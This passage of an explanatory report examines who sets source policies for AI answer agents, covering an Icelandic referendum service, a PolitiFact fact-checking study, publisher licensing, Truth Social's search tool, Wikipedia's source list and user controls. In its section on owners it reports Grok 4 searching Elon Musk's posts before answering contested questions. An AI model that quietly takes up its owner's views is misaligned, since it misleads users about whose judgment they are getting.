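The model didn't necessarily disobey four times in five, because the prompt allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short. A page can also be trustworthy without being on the list, and nobody reviewed the sources cited in this test, so it can't show whether the list improved them. Still, a developer who writes such a list would be wrong to assume that the agent will mostly keep to it. Prompts were also a weak remedy for repetition bias, and training worked better.

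A developer could instead enforce the list in software. In this case, that would have excluded RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, which was not on the list. The list included European Movement Ireland, which promotes engagement with the EU, although the same prompt warned against relying on advocacy groups for facts.

Small technical choices can also change how often a system cites a source. The system never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers prepared for review, but in the prompt test it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Both runs used the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. The known differences were that the test required citations in a structured format and took place a few days apart from the main run. An audit of one setup may therefore not hold for another that uses the same model.

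### When the corpus contains the answer

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* describes a test of curation under much easier conditions. In 2025 the researchers gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact's fact-checkers had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Reasoning and search models rated about 6,000 claims, and standard models about 12,000. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that matched PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched. The researchers combined the two as

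F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and averaged the result over the six ratings, so a perfect score is 1.

Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini's models scored lower with search and rarely cited sources. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles improved every model's score, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with them and no web search.

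The two GPT search models cited PolitiFact itself more than any other site. FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN, senate.gov and cdc.gov were also among their most-cited sources. The sources tended to have high NewsGuard ratings and left-leaning audiences, even excluding PolitiFact.

To reach the 0.90 figure, the models mostly had to find PolitiFact's verdict and copy it, because each summary ended with the verdict and the right summary was among the top six results for 98% of claims. The study shows that models will use a good source when they have one, but it can't show that curation improves their judgment on claims nobody has checked. In Iceland, where the corpus often had no answer, the same approach left half the questions unresolved.

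Someone also has to choose what goes into the corpus or onto the list. In the PolitiFact study, that choice also determined what counted as true.

### Developers and the publishers they pay

The company that builds an agent is best placed to make the agent's source policy work, because it controls the training, the search tool and the default settings. It can also pay publishers, which helps fund the reporting that agents rely on.

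The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in late 2025 for its report *Revealed* (2026). ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from its pages. OpenAI told City AM that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and respects publishers' opt-outs (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*).

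OpenAI's deal can't fully explain the Guardian's lead, since the Guardian was also the most common source in Google's Gemini (53% of answers), which didn't cite the BBC either. Blocking doesn't always work, as the BBC still supplied 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. Perplexity says it respects such blocks. It also says it uses outside companies' crawlers and has changed its contracts so that they respect blocks too.

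IPPR worries that if licensed publishers appear more prominently, small and local outlets will disappear from answers because they are less likely to get licensing deals. Readers would find this hard to notice, because an answer doesn't show which outlets the agent couldn't use.

### Owners

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of 64 citations referred to Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

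In *Grok*, the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments despite the one-word limit.

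Grok's instructions didn't mention Musk. Grok was supposed to use sources representing all parties and assume that media viewpoints were biased. Willison guessed that Grok had reasoned from the facts that xAI made it and Musk owned xAI, and xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It had already said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

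Apparently nobody wrote a policy of searching for Musk's views, but an earlier source policy was deliberate. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without approval and Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line. Users caught it because they could read the prompt, but the prompt wouldn't have exposed the searches for Musk's views. To find those, users had to see what Grok had searched for.

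Musk has also openly pressed for different sources. Futurism reported that in June 2025, after Grok cited Media Matters and Rolling Stone, he told it "Your sourcing is terrible" and promised an update. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions, using its prompts from different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, updates up to 11 July had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them. One prompt included an instruction not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media".

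These prompts seem to have changed Grok's conclusions much more than the Icelandic list changed Gemini's citations. A prompt can directly influence how a model interprets what it reads, but it can't add pages to the search results. The Times' test also can't isolate the effect of the advice on sources, because xAI changed other instructions too, such as one to give "politically incorrect" answers.

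One argument for letting an agent's owner set the source policy is that newspaper owners have opinions too, and readers can choose between newspapers. An owner can also correct a mistake within hours and is an obvious person to hold responsible. But users may not know an agent's leanings as well as readers usually know a newspaper's, and an owner has the strongest interest in the answers to questions about himself.

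### Operators, including public bodies

A business that builds an agent on someone else's model can have good reasons to restrict the agent's sources. For example, a hospital might limit its agent to the hospital's own clinical guidelines because its doctors have to follow them.

Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social, launched a search tool in August 2025 that uses Perplexity's technology. Axios put seven questions to the tool and to Perplexity's public website (*Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, 2025). Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers, and the two services had no sources in common. Perplexity said any limit on sources would come from the customer. Trump Media's announcement mentioned no restrictions, and the company didn't respond to Axios.

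The answers were mostly similar. Android Authority also found a narrow range of sources but no significant bias in the answers it received. This is only partly reassuring, because several of Axios' questions, such as whether Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, had well-documented answers that a model can give from memory whatever sources it is allowed to cite. A narrow list would probably matter more for recent events or disputed policies. Users also can't account for a restriction they haven't been told about.

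Evrópuvefur is also an operator, and the Icelandic researchers are cautious about public bodies that curate sources. An approved list would make answers more reliable, but it would also concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains it, and the researchers see a conflict with open access to information. Iceland's foreign ministry, part of the government that called the referendum, funded the service. The ministry had no role in the evaluation, but a list that left out the main anti-EU outlets would look suspicious to many voters even if every exclusion was justified. What official curators publish can also change with the government, as the CDC's page on autism did.

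The researchers prefer measuring and disclosing how trustworthy the cited sources are. They suggest that independent experts could label sources but not remove them.

### Communities

Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a public list that sorts frequently discussed sources into five categories, from generally reliable to blacklisted. They settle the ratings in open discussions, where anyone can read the reasons and argue for a change. This is rarely possible with a company's ranking.

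Critics say that the editors share a political bias. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee, complained to the Wikimedia Foundation that the list favours left-wing outlets and that Wikipedia's bias affects AI systems (the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*). In *Abolish source blacklists*, Wikipedia's co-founder Sanger calls the list one-sided and wants editors to be free to cite the outlets it excludes, since these can contain valid information. The Wikipedian's *The Right’s War on Wikipedia* replies to a similar complaint that the common rating "deprecated" means discouraged, not banned, and that Wikipedia blacklists sites only for spam. As with NewsGuard, a gap between left and right in the ratings isn't enough to show bias.

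An agent could easily use the list more crudely than its makers intend. Editors are supposed to consider context, while a software filter would simply admit or exclude a site. In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged several pages on the news portal Vísir as untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces by members of the public rather than newsroom reporting. Another reviewer flagged a page as untrustworthy evidence for a claim but considered it a good source for what people were saying about that claim. A single rating for each website could not capture either distinction.

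### Users

Users can now set part of the policy themselves. In ChatGPT's deep research mode, they can limit the search to websites they list or give those sites more weight while the agent searches the rest of the web, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google lets people choose preferred sources, and since May 2026 it has labelled links to them in its AI answers. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reports that people have chosen more than 345,000 different sources. Google describes the labels as a way to spot these links, which gives users much less control than deciding what the agent reads.

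User control avoids giving a company or a government power over what everyone reads, and it suits people who know a field. A cardiologist may have better reasons for her list of journals than any developer has for its default. But most people asking about a drug, like Goldman's novice, lack the knowledge needed to choose sources. They may also choose outlets they expect to agree with. If a user confined the search to the five sites that carry A's article, the agent would find only support for the drug and miss what F and G had concluded. With the looser setting, it could still find those conclusions.
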